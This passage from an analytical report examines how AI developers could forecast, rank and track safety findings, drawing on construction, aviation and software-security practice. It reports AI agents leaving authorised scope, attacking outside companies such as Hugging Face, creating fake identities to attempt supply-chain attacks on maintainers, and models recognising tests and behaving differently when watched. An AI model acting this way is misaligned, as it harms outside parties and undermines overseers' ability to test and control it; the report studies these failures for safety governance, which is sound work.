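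A test of the model without these protections could therefore overstate the danger to customers a hundredfold. But the Hugging Face break-in happened in a research environment that lacked them, so the higher rate applied there. A developer that forecasts only how its models will behave for customers could miss the risk in research environments, where they have done the most damage.

A 99% reduction can also leave many failures. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on OpenAI's next flagship model, reports a 48.2% failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards on what appears to be the same test. If the safeguards cut that by 99%, about 0.5% of runs would still fail, or nearly 100 in 20,000. OpenAI hasn't published the rate with safeguards, and the actual number could be much lower because ordinary customers rarely give an agent an impossible hacking task.

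### Simulated networks and the live internet

In its July tests, the UK AI Security Institute put models on a simulated network but left them connected to the real internet. It ran the challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. During the tests, Mythos 5 tried to trick a software maintainer.

The 8% rate is hard to apply elsewhere because of the test conditions. The institute had switched off the classifiers that block hacking, and it gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. It told them which simulated networks they could attack but, according to OpenAI, did not explicitly tell them how they could use the internet. Agents with clearer instructions might have behaved better.

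Outside testers have seen similar behaviour from GPT-6 Astra in simulations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra created fake identities and attempted simulated supply-chain attacks on the maintainers of open-source software. Such an attack slips malicious code into software that other people rely on. Mythos 5 had tried much the same thing on a real maintainer in July, so this behaviour isn't confined to simulations.

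But these results come from different models, so they can't show whether a model's behavior in a simulation predicts what it will do on the live internet. Testing this would require giving one model the same task in both settings, and the live test could harm real people.

Astra's results also show the risk of relying on a single test. On OpenAI's own test, prompted by the Hugging Face incident, Sol went outside its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. But Astra attempted the simulated attacks when outsiders tested it. Socket criticises OpenAI for leaving such outside findings out of its launch announcement.

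Both results could be right, because OpenAI may have trained Astra to avoid the specific behaviour its own test measures. The improvement seems to extend beyond that test, though. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was also less likely than Sol to take destructive actions in realistic browsing and office tasks. Even so, if OpenAI had recorded a finding that its agents leave their assigned scope and closed it because of the 0% result, the outside tests suggest the finding would still have been unremedied.

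### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records from every type of conventional test. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, so the replay method largely avoided the problem of the model recognizing tests.

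Forecasts based on test results could be far too low if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it classifies 99% of tests and 95% of real conversations correctly, it will misbehave in 0.01% of tests and 0.95% of real conversations. The tests would understate the real rate by a factor of 95.

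This example is probably too pessimistic for GPT-5.2, because being able to identify a test when asked is different from thinking about it during a task. The model's written reasoning mentioned being tested 26.8% of the time in tests for scheming (secretly working against its developer), compared with 0.018% in real conversations. Some models may recognise a test without writing it down, so these figures don't show how often that recognition affects behaviour.

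Some tests have already failed for this sort of reason. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment tests could not distinguish models in normal use from "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, found no extreme misalignment in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought its tests provided little evidence, according to a passage from the model's system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

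Believing it is being tested doesn't always make a model behave better. The Claude models that broke into real companies had apparently taken them for part of a simulation. In its technical paper on its July tests, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison, the institute also reports that it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. A model that suspects a test may behave better in a conversation about ethics but more recklessly in a hacking exercise, so testers can't correct for the problem by assuming that real use is always worse.

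### Fixes that change the outcome

A forecast, like any other warning, can look mistaken if it prompts a fix. For example, a simulation might predict 50 lies per 100,000 answers, but users might encounter only 10 because the developer retrained the model before release.

OpenAI has already used its simulations to guide fixes and release decisions, so when its forecasts don't match real use, it will be hard to tell whether the fix worked or the forecast was wrong. One way to find out is to replay the same conversations with both the original and the repaired model. Suppose the forecast was 50 lies per 100,000 answers and the repaired model tells 10. If the original model tells 50, the fix probably explains the gap. If it also tells about 10, the forecast was probably wrong. For a model that can attack outside systems, the developer would have to run this test in a sealed environment, and a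 failure to contain the original model could cause the incident that the fix was meant to prevent.

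## How to tell a serious warning from a benign finding

Even if a developer could forecast exactly how often each fault will appear, someone would still have to decide which faults are dangerous. Researchers in the construction industry have tested how well people make that kind of judgement.

### Predicting accidents on building sites

The Construction Industry Institute's *Precursors of High-impact, Low-frequency Events, Including Fatalities* (2016) describes RT-321, a project in which safety specialists tried to predict serious accidents from information about a job before it went wrong.

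To decide which jobs to examine, the team first took 505 injury reports, estimated the energy of each hazard from heights, weights and speeds, and compared it with the severity of the injury. Very few fatal or near-fatal injuries involved less than 1,500 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of an average-sized man standing eight feet up, so the team used that as the threshold for a closer look.

It then listed 44 possible precursors, such as fatigue and working alone, and turned them into a questionnaire. In the main experiment, specialists read the answers for 19 high-energy jobs. Nine had finished safely, seven had produced near misses, and three had killed or disabled someone. Academics on the team removed the outcomes, and at least seven specialists judged each job independently before discussing it.

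| | Near miss or serious injury | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|
| Majority predicted trouble | 10 | 3 |
| Majority predicted safety | 0 | 6 |

The specialists' majority judgment was right about 16 of the 19 jobs, or 84%, and its three errors were all false alarms. Someone tossing a coin would do that well about once in 450 attempts. People from outside the team, with one to 44 years in the industry, got 12 of 16 right, or 75%.

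These results are less impressive at a realistic base rate. More than half of the jobs in the experiment had gone wrong, so 10 of the 13 predictions of trouble were correct. If only 1 in 1,000 high-energy jobs went wrong on real sites, then out of 10,000 jobs the specialists would catch all 10 bad ones but would also flag a third of the rest, about 3,330. The positive predictive value would fall from 77% to 0.3%.

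The team also built a statistical model and a simple scorecard of 16 precursors, each worth one or two points. If a job scores four or more, the institute recommends stopping work until someone corrects the problem. Fatigue and improvisation together are enough to reach that score. The model predicted all ten new cases correctly, which the institute calls "nearly perfect skill", but nine of the ten were near misses, so predicting trouble every time would have got nine right. The test included only one safe job, which is far too few to measure how often the model raises false alarms.

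The experiment also compared near misses with serious injuries and found no significant difference in their precursors. The institute concluded that companies should investigate both with equal seriousness. That may be good advice, but the sample included so few serious injuries that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

The academics had to change the tense of some answers to hide the outcomes, which suggests that people filled in at least some questionnaires after the event. If so, knowing the outcome could have affected their answers.

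### How outcomes distort judgement

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) tested how learning an event's outcome affects people's judgment of it. People who were told an outcome judged it to have been more likely, even when the report was false. They also changed their minds about which facts in the description were relevant, and were mostly unaware that the outcome had influenced them. A building-site foreman who knows that somebody fell may remember the missing guardrail and forget ten ordinary details that suggested nobody would fall.

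Other researchers have had mixed results repeating the 1975 experiments. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. But the evidence for hindsight bias goes well beyond those experiments. *Hindsight bias* (2012), a review of the research, counts more than 800 papers that discuss the bias and cites evidence of it in medical diagnosis, labour disputes and other fields.

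When luck prevents harm, people can mistake a near miss for a success. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, but differently after a failure.

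In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't. They felt safer, although they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of how likely failure was. A developer therefore can't assume that listing the correct probability of failure on a ticket will make managers cautious.

The description of a near miss can change how people respond to it. Dillon's *Close encounters* summarises research on natural hazards which found that people were less likely to prepare if they saw a near miss as a disaster they had avoided, and more likely to prepare if the description stressed how the event had almost caused harm. An engineer could write "the agent reached the internet but took no data" or "the agent reached the internet and found a working login". Both might be true of the same event, but the second would probably get a faster response.

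Nobody appears to have tested this wording effect on AI safety staff. The effect could also make them overreact, because a determined writer can describe almost any finding as a narrow escape.

### Why counting small events can mislead

H. W. Heinrich, an early writer on industrial safety, estimated that of 330 accidents of the same kind involving the same person, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers often draw these numbers as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the small accidents at the bottom would proportionally reduce the serious ones at the top.

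Occupational Health & Safety's *Serious Injury Prevention* (2005) gives American figures that contradict this. Between 1973 and 2001, the rate of all work-related injuries and illnesses in private industry fell by 50%, but the rate of cases that led to lost workdays fell by only 18%. The death rate fell by 14% between 1992 and 2002, but that period is much shorter, so the comparison with injuries is rough.

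Workplace deaths may also occur in different jobs from most minor injuries. Skilled tradespeople made up about 20% of the United Auto Workers union but 41% of its members' deaths over 20 years, a death rate about 2.8 times that of other members. They mostly did repairs and other non-routine work, often near sources of high energy. An analyst who had reviewed more than 1,000 investigation reports concluded that data on frequent accidents seldom include the causes of the rare, severe ones.

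Small events can warn of a serious one if they come from the same fault. The article describes workers who occasionally got a minor jolt from a damaged tray of electrical cables. Nobody acted on the work orders to repair it, the workers came to accept the jolts as normal, and the cables eventually killed someone. A manager who counted the jolts separately could have seen the danger, but they would have been easy to miss in a total that included cut fingers and twisted ankles.

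An AI developer's total can mislead in the same way. Suppose a developer records 990 cases in which a model wrongly refused a harmless request, and 10 in which an agent went outside its permitted network. The next year, the refusals fall by half and the network cases double. The total falls from 1,000 to 515, so a board that watched only the total would see a large improvement even though the more dangerous problem got worse.

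### How security teams rank software flaws

Software companies often learn of more flaws than they can fix quickly, so they regularly have to decide which ones are serious. Many begin with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates severity from 0 to 10 based on how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage could follow. A severe flaw may never attract an attacker, so some companies also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will try to use a flaw in the next 30 days. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publishes a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used.

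An invented example shows the trade-off. A company has 10,000 flaws, and attackers will use 500 of them.

| What the company fixes | Flaws fixed | Of these, used by attackers | Share of the 500 covered | Share of fixes that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything with a high severity score | 5,000 | 400 | 80% | 8% |
| Everything with a high predicted chance of attack | 1,000 | 350 | 70% | 35% |
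| Only flaws that attackers have already used elsewhere | 200 | 200 | 40% | 100% |

Using the prediction score covers slightly fewer of the dangerous flaws than using the severity score, but takes a fifth of the work. Using the list of known attacks involves no wasted effort in this example, but it misses 300 flaws, and the first victim gets no warning because a flaw is listed only after it has been used in an attack.

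AI developers could copy part of this method by recording how much harm a jailbreak could do separately from how likely people are to use it, and by raising the jailbreak's priority once people start sharing it online. A reliable prediction score would be much harder to build, because it needs a long record of which flaws attackers did and did not use, and developers have published nothing comparable for AI findings.

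These methods would also have missed the flaws that OpenAI's agents used in its package service. The software's maker didn't know about them, so no one could have scored or listed them. A developer whose agents can discover new flaws has to ask what an agent could reach if it found one.

### Six tests for an AI finding

Evidence from other industries and from incidents at AI developers suggests six tests. Nobody has tried them on AI findings with the outcomes hidden. Because they come partly from studying past accidents, they will probably fit those accidents better than new ones.

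The first test of a finding is the worst harm that could credibly follow from it. The RT-321 team applied this test when it used energy to decide which jobs needed a closer look. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is what the system can reach, including logins, network connections, money and other agents. A harm should count as credible only if somebody can describe each step from the fault to the harm, using the abilities of the current model or the next one. This will usually rule out a finding such as an out-of-date document template. However, the test depends on imagination, and engineers at Davis-Besse had not imagined the cavity in the reactor's head.

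The next thing to check is how many barriers against an incident remain. Nuclear analysts base their scores on this number, and RT-321's scorecard gives a missing barrier double weight. A developer should count a barrier only if somebody has tested it recently, and should check whether other open findings weaken it. Inspectors at Davis-Besse scored connected faults separately and missed the connection.

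If a finding returns after a fix, the fix probably didn't remove the cause. Suppose engineers are 80% confident in a repair. If the repair worked, there is a 2% chance that something else will produce the same fault within a month. If it failed, there is a 60% chance that the fault will return. When the fault does return, the probability that the repair failed rises from 20% to 88%:

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 0.88

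A repeat finding is strong evidence about whether a problem was repaired, but it gives little indication of how dangerous the problem is. Donelson and colleagues found that repeated accounting weaknesses predicted fraud no better than new ones, although they had very few cases. A repeat finding deserves more attention mainly when the possible harm is serious, as it was when foam kept breaking off the space shuttle's fuel tank.

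Rising frequency or severity is also a warning, but only if the developer measures it fairly. If cases of an agent ignoring instructions go from 10 in 10,000 runs to 30 in 60,000, the count has tripled while the rate has halved. Better reporting can also raise a count. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes Peter Madsen's finding that NASA catalogued near misses better when its leaders put more emphasis on safety and the importance of projects. Columbia launched during a period of low reporting, so the low count was not evidence of safety.

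Severity needs its own measure, because serious cases can multiply while the overall rate stays level, as they did in OpenAI's training run.

A finding matters more when several systems share its cause, because one fault can then produce many failures or defeat several barriers at once. In the accounting studies, company-wide weaknesses predicted fraud, but narrow ones did not. The clearest example involving AI developers is the testing company Irregular, whose misconfigured tests let models from more than one developer attack real companies.

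The last test is whether models are becoming better at exploiting the weakness. The evidence on this is thinner, because no developer has published a long record of how successive models dealt with the same unfixed weakness. But Mythos 5 took far more unauthorised actions than GPT-5.6 Sol in the British hacking tests, so the choice of model can matter. A rating should therefore hold only until the model changes, even if the weakness stays the same.

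Of the six tests, credible harm and remaining barriers should carry the most weight because they determine whether a finding needs immediate action. The other four mostly help judge how likely the harm is, how far it could spread, or whether an earlier repair worked. High scores on those four barely matter if the worst harm is trivial.

### Two findings compared

In this invented example, a developer's chatbot refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program because it mistakes the question for one about violence. The developer has fixed the error three times, but it keeps coming back. In the same week, an agent opens a public web page from a test environment that should be offline. The page is harmless, and the agent does nothing else.

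| Test | Refusal error | Network access |
|---|---|---|
| Worst credible harm | A user has to look elsewhere for a harmless answer | An agent attacks an outside company |
| Barriers left | The user can rephrase the question | Only a monitor, which took two days to notice |
| Return after a fix | Returned after three fixes | First known case |
| Frequency or severity | Up from 1,000 to 4,000 cases a week, with no increase in use | One case, so no trend |
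| Shared cause | Affects every chat product | Unknown, but 40 other test environments have the same settings |
| Growing capability | Makes little difference | The next model, due in a month, is better at hacking |

The refusal error clearly meets three tests (return, frequency and shared cause), and the network access clearly meets three others (harm, barriers and capability). A developer would rank the two findings equally if it counted the tests each one meets, but would rank the refusal error far higher if it counted cases.

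The network access is much more serious because the main barrier has already failed. Staff should stop that environment, save its logs and check the other 40 before running anything else in them. They should also estimate how many cases the monitor missed. If it checks a random 20% of runs, one detected case suggests about five in total, although an estimate from a single case is very uncertain.

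The finding may still have an innocent explanation. If the page came from an approved store of saved web pages, the agent never reached the internet and staff can restart the tests. The investigation would have taken them a few hours.

The refusal error can go into the normal queue, but an engineer should identify its cause first. If someone accidentally loaded the wrong version of a safety classifier, the same mistake might also let dangerous requests through. The rating could also change with context. Wrongly refusing a question about a computer program is a nuisance, but in a service that advises people about poisoning, a wrong refusal could lead to a death.

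### Missed warnings and false alarms

Staff often have to act before they can answer all six questions. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI adopted a rule for its most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary. Its monitoring system pages staff at any hour, and they can end the experiment. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

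The new rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to let a test continue. On June 27, the on-call staff let the hacking test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have needed evidence that the alert was false, but agents really were scanning the network.

The rule still might not have stopped the June test, because staff might not have rated network scanning among the most severe alerts. They might also have dismissed the alert as a "false positive", which could mean either that the activity didn't happen or that it happened but was harmless. Someone running a hacking test could easily call scanning harmless. OpenAI says it is developing a framework that defines which behaviours require escalation. Whether it would catch a case like this depends largely on how it treats behaviour that is normal in a test but dangerous outside it.

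A half-hour delay can also be too long. By OpenAI's own timeline, its agents uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face at 04:35 on July 11. Three minutes later, a Hugging Face server disclosed internal information, and by 05:04 agents had posted Hugging Face's login details on their message board. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning, and up to an hour could pass before staff had to pause anything. An alert triggered by the upload could therefore have come too late to prevent the theft of the login details, but one triggered three days earlier, when agents first reached the internet, would have left plenty of time.

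False alarms also take up time. Suppose the system pages staff 500 times a year, and they can't clear 100 of the alerts in time. If each of those causes a four-hour pause, the rule takes up 400 hours a year. If a serious incident would set the company back 100 days, or 2,400 hours, the rule is worthwhile as long as it prevents at least one incident every six years. With 5,000 pages a year and the same proportions, it would have to prevent about 1.7 incidents a year. Both figures leave out the harm to outside companies, which is a good reason to accept more false alarms than the developer's own losses would justify.

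Too many alerts can also make staff worse at recognising real ones, a problem known as *alarm fatigue*. The next table compares two invented monitors.

| | Pages a month | Real cases that trigger a page | Real pages that staff recognise | Real cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive monitor | 500 | 95% | 50% | about 48% |
| Selective monitor | 50 | 80% | 90% | 72% |

In a hypothetical example, a more sensitive monitor catches fewer real cases than a less sensitive one because tired staff dismiss half of its correct alerts. Reviewers at Anthropic did dismiss some correct flags on training environments as false alarms, though fatigue may not have been the reason.

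OpenAI's rule offers some protection against fatigue, because staff who run out of time are supposed to pause the activity rather than ignore the alert. But the rule also gives them a reason to declare an alert false, because dismissing it lets the work continue. If pauses delay a release, managers may also press for a narrower definition of a severe alert. A second person could check a sample of the dismissed alerts, preferably without knowing what happened afterwards.

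Shorter, narrower pauses would make it easier to decide whether to stop work after a warning. OpenAI is building tools that can halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task, so that staff can stop suspicious work quickly. A one-day pause breaks even if it has a 1% chance of preventing a 100-day incident. If staff can stop only the affected test and clear the alert in an hour, the break-even chance falls to about 0.04%, or 1 in 2,400.

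## What records would be needed to test the link at AI developers

To test whether unremedied findings lead to serious incidents, a researcher would need the history of every finding at several AI developers, including findings that were not followed by an incident. Public records start with incidents, so they leave out most of those findings.

### What databases and developers record now

Public databases differ in how they treat near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts cases of "near harm" as well as harm, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). The AIAAIC Repository also takes events that could have caused harm, but only once they become public. The OECD's news monitor counts an event as an incident only if it led to harm, and as a hazard if it could plausibly do so. An agent that reached the internet and then stopped could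 appear in all three, but only if somebody outside the company heard about it.

Sidhu and colleagues also propose a standard form for reporting incidents. Reports on this form would contain much more detail than a news story, but they would still lack most of the information needed to test the link.

| What the test needs | Closest entry on the proposed form | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Date found | Date somebody detected the incident | Date somebody first recorded the underlying fault |
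| Severity when found | Harm the incident caused | A rating made before anyone knew the outcome |
| Owner and deadline | Name and role of the person reporting | Who had to fix the fault, and by when |
| Fix | Date the system returned to normal | What engineers changed, and whether that removed the cause |
| Verification | None | Who retested the fix, how, and with what result |
| Recurrence | None | A link to earlier findings of the same fault |
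| Linked incident | Optional box for "known limitations" relevant to the incident | A reference number for each earlier finding |

People filling in the form mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. This would be useful in a study because a researcher calculating a fault's exposure needs to know whether the start date came from a log or a guess.

Developers probably hold more information than they publish. The same paper surveys the public safety policies of 11 developers. Eight explicitly describe bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and four explicitly describe ways for employees to escalate concerns. None of the survey's summaries mentions near misses or explains how the developer confirms that a fix has removed a fault.

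A company may keep the necessary facts in separate systems. The red team's record may describe the attack and its severity, the auditor's record may list the owner and the deadline, and the security team's log may record the incident. Unless all three use the same reference number for the same fault, somebody has to match them afterwards, when knowing about the incident can influence which findings seem relevant.

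The list of incidents is incomplete too. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that OpenAI expects its review of agent logs to take months and has been notifying dozens of outside parties. They also report that Transluce, an independent laboratory, searched public records of web scans and found agent activity of this kind from March 2026, whereas the earliest known activity had been from May. A study that relied only on developers' own lists would classify some findings as harmless because nobody had discovered the harm yet.

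### What the laws require

Three sets of rules require developers to report certain incidents. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

- death or injury after somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model)
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- death or injury after a developer loses control of a model
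- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last can apply before anyone is harmed. Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition.

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by actual harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can sign to show they comply with the act, sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting these incidents, depending on severity.

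| Rules | What triggers an incident report | Does a near miss trigger one? | Does an unremedied finding trigger one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Only deception that meets all the conditions | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | Only deception that meets all the conditions | No |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Not by itself | Not by itself |
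| EU Code of Practice | Serious incident | Not by itself | Not by itself |

California's definition may exclude even the best-known cases. Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude that nearly every incident on their list "appears to fall outside it", though they leave judging any particular incident to a separate legal analysis. The Hugging Face break-in may fall outside the definition because nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the agents mostly attacked other companies' systems rather than deceiving OpenAI. If the break-in didn't have to be reported, the sighting of a message board in late May almost certainly didn't either.

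Regular risk reports could be another source of records. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to report on risks from their own use of their models every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The laws leave the contents largely to the developer. Delaney and colleagues suggest including logs of misbehaviour that staff have observed and cases of reward hacking, which would capture some near misses.

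A similar proposal, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), would have developers describe which worrying behaviours they monitor, how they plan to respond, and how they review their practices after an incident. These disclosures would show that a company has a process for handling findings, but not what became of any particular finding. If each quarterly report also listed the serious findings that remain open, and each finding kept the same reference number, a regulator could see that a finding from January was still open in October.

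Few governments are ready to collect such reports. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Who could keep the records

An internal audit team is an obvious choice to keep these records, because auditors already record owners, deadlines and follow-up checks. The EU Code also gives developers a reason to set one up. Companies that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risks, and must report the results to the board (Gomez et al.). They can choose who does this work.

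Gomez and colleagues write that auditors could examine a model's behaviour, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or how the company makes decisions. Results about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, since people keep finding new jailbreaks, while results about decision-making last longest. Audit timing also matters because results go out of date. The paper cites an estimate that a major model comes out about every 110 days, and a company releasing models at that pace would put out roughly three between annual audits.

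Auditors would also need more than policy documents. To confirm that a fault is gone, they may need incident records, test results, logs and code, and each extra person with access to these is a security risk. The paper describes ways to limit the risk, such as letting auditors read the most sensitive material only in a controlled environment. It also describes advantages of having an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists, because the head can see material that outsiders can't, and the specialists add expertise and credibility.

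Most developers had promised little of this when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 companies. Seven scored 0% for internal audit, and the best, Microsoft, scored 50%. The scores measure written commitments rather than practice, and some are out of date. OpenAI, for example, scored 0% but has since advertised for someone to lead an audit team. Anthropic had promised outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to whether it had followed its own procedures. Such a review could confirm that staff had followed the procedure for closing a ticket without establishing whether the fault was still there.

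All 12 companies scored 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. A company that can withhold outsiders' findings can change a study's results. Suppose outsiders find 20 serious faults, 4 of which later lead to incidents. If the company withholds 10 that have not led to incidents so far, the share of disclosed faults followed by an incident rises from 20% to 40%. If it instead withholds the 4 that did, the share falls to zero.

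### How to run a direct study

Researchers would ask several developers to enrol every finding above a minimum severity on the day it is recorded. An outside body would store a dated copy of each severity rating where the developer could not change it. If a more capable model later made the fault more dangerous, staff would add a new rating and keep the old one. Without this rule, someone could change a finding's rating from "medium" in May to "critical" after a break-in in July, and the ratings would appear to have predicted the break-in.

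The researchers would then follow each finding until an independent tester confirmed the fix, and for some time afterwards. They would mainly compare the rate of incidents while findings were open with the rate after verified fixes.

Fixes that do nothing can appear to reduce risk unless researchers count the months before a fix as open time and the months after it as fixed time. Suppose that 1,000 findings each have a 1% chance a month of leading to an incident, and that the company's fixes have no effect. About 59 findings lead to an incident in the first six months. Engineers then fix half of the remaining 941, and about 6% of each half lead to an incident in the next six months. Researchers who grouped findings only by whether they were ever fixed would report incidents for 6% of the fixed findings and 16% of the others. The fixes would seem to cut the risk by almost two-thirds, only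 because a finding had to go six months without an incident before anyone could fix it. Counting open and fixed months separately gives a rate of 1% a month for both.

Researchers also need to adjust for severity. Sensible engineers fix the worst faults first, so fixing can look harmful because the fixed faults were riskier to begin with. In this invented example, a fix halves the risk of every finding.

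| | Fixed findings | Incidents | Open findings | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 800 | 40 (5%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Minor | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| All | 1,000 | 42 (4.2%) | 1,000 | 36 (3.6%) |

Overall, the fixed findings look more dangerous than the open ones because most of them were severe to begin with. Comparing findings of the same severity corrects for this, but no rating captures everything that worries an engineer, so some distortion would probably remain. A company could remove it for minor findings by choosing at random which to fix first, but severe findings should not be left open for an experiment.

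Researchers would need to make a similar adjustment for exposure, comparing incidents per thousand runs as well as per month. For this, developers would have to record how often the affected system ran, which model it used and what it could access.

Someone must also decide which findings contributed to each incident, ideally a panel that does not know whether each finding was open or fixed at the time. Lemieux and Abouzeid set a precedent by rating their confidence that an AI agent had carried out an action separately from their confidence in the explanation for it. Investigators were sure that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face but disagreed about why. A panel could record each link between a finding and an incident as probable or doubtful, and researchers could check whether the result depended on the doubtful links.

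The panel should examine incidents with no earlier finding as well, so that the study can also measure sensitivity.

### How many findings it would take

Suppose that 5% of fixed findings and 10% of open ones lead to an incident within the study period. The standard formula for the number of findings needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90] ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² ≈ 430

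The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference in either direction to 5% if none exists. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

A large developer might record 860 findings in a year, but the incidents would take much longer to accumulate. The study's expected total is 65 incidents, with about 22 among the 430 fixed findings and 43 among the 430 open ones. If six developers each had one serious incident a year, reaching 65 would take almost 11 years, and nobody would still be using the models from the start of the study.

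The assumed rates are also high. If the true rates were 0.5% and 1%, the study would need about 4,700 findings in each group under the same formula. The expected number of incidents would hardly change, at about 70, because statistical power depends mostly on the number of incidents.

The formula assumes that findings have independent outcomes, but at AI developers they often won't. Several findings can lead to the same incident, as they did before the Hugging Face break-in. If findings came in sets of three that always shared the same outcome, each set would provide no more evidence than a single finding, and the study would need about 1,290 findings in each group.

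Findings at one company also share managers, models and security. This is a serious problem for a study that asks whether companies with large backlogs have more incidents. Statisticians describe the resemblance within a company with a number, ρ, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If k companies have m findings each, the findings are worth only this many independent ones:

km ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

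With six companies and a ρ of only 0.02, 200 findings from each (1,200 in all) provide as much information as about 241 independent findings. Collecting 2,000 from each raises that number only to about 293, and no amount of data from the same six companies can raise it above 300. The study needs 860, so it must include more companies.

Comparing open and fixed findings within the same company avoids much of this problem, because the same management is responsible for both. Such a study could show whether fixing a finding makes an incident less likely, but not whether a company with 400 open findings is more dangerous than one with 40.

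Researchers could get an earlier answer by using near misses as the outcome. If near misses followed 20% of fixed findings and 40% of open ones, the study would need only about 80 findings in each group. Even if it showed that open findings lead to near misses, researchers would still have to show that near misses lead to serious harm. Staff might also report near misses more carefully for faults they already knew about, which would make the open findings look worse.

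### What happens when people know they are being counted

A count of open findings may stop being informative once a board or regulator judges people by it. Staff can close findings before anyone has tested the fix, merge ten into one, or relabel them as accepted risks. Locking severity ratings doesn't help if staff rate findings too low at the start. The most damaging response would be to test less. A company that halved its red team's hours might report half as many new findings without having fixed any faults, so its record would improve even though it had become less safe.

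Confidential reporting takes away part of the incentive. Companies could send their findings to an outside body that kept their names separate, as NASA's scheme does for pilots, and researchers would see codes instead of company names. Charnock and colleagues favour a version of this for details about internal models, in which the public would get summaries and regulators and trusted third parties would get the sensitive material. Employees also need protection. Stelling and colleagues gave their highest scores for this to Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which had both promised anonymous reporting channels.

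Codes provide little protection in an industry with so few leading companies. Anyone who read about agents taking over a package service would know which developer was involved. Removing such details would protect the company but could also remove the facts that link a finding to an incident. A lawsuit might also force disclosure, and OpenAI already faces several. If reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports may only mean that people have become more willing to report, as with the pilots.

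Independent checks can detect false closures more directly. An auditor could pick closed findings at random and test each fix with new variants of the original attack. If 10% of a company's closures are false, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9³⁰). Estimating the rate precisely takes a larger sample. If 11 of 60 sampled fixes fail, the true share could be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

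These checks depend on the tester's skill, and if a weak retest misses a fault, the fault will be counted as fixed. The company may also have retired the model in which the fault first appeared. The most important limitation is that sampling closed findings cannot reveal faults that nobody recorded.

Outsiders have to search for those themselves. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. An auditor could compare a list like his with the company's own tracker. If outsiders found 20 faults and the tracker already contained 15 of them, the company would be recording much of what could be found. If it contained only 2, the company might be hiding faults or might be bad at finding them, and the comparison can't show which.

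A board could judge managers by that overlap and by the share of fixes that pass a retest, instead of by the number of open findings. Searching harder for problems would then improve a manager's results. A manager could still raise the pass rate by closing only the easy findings, so the board would also need to see the age and severity of the findings still open.
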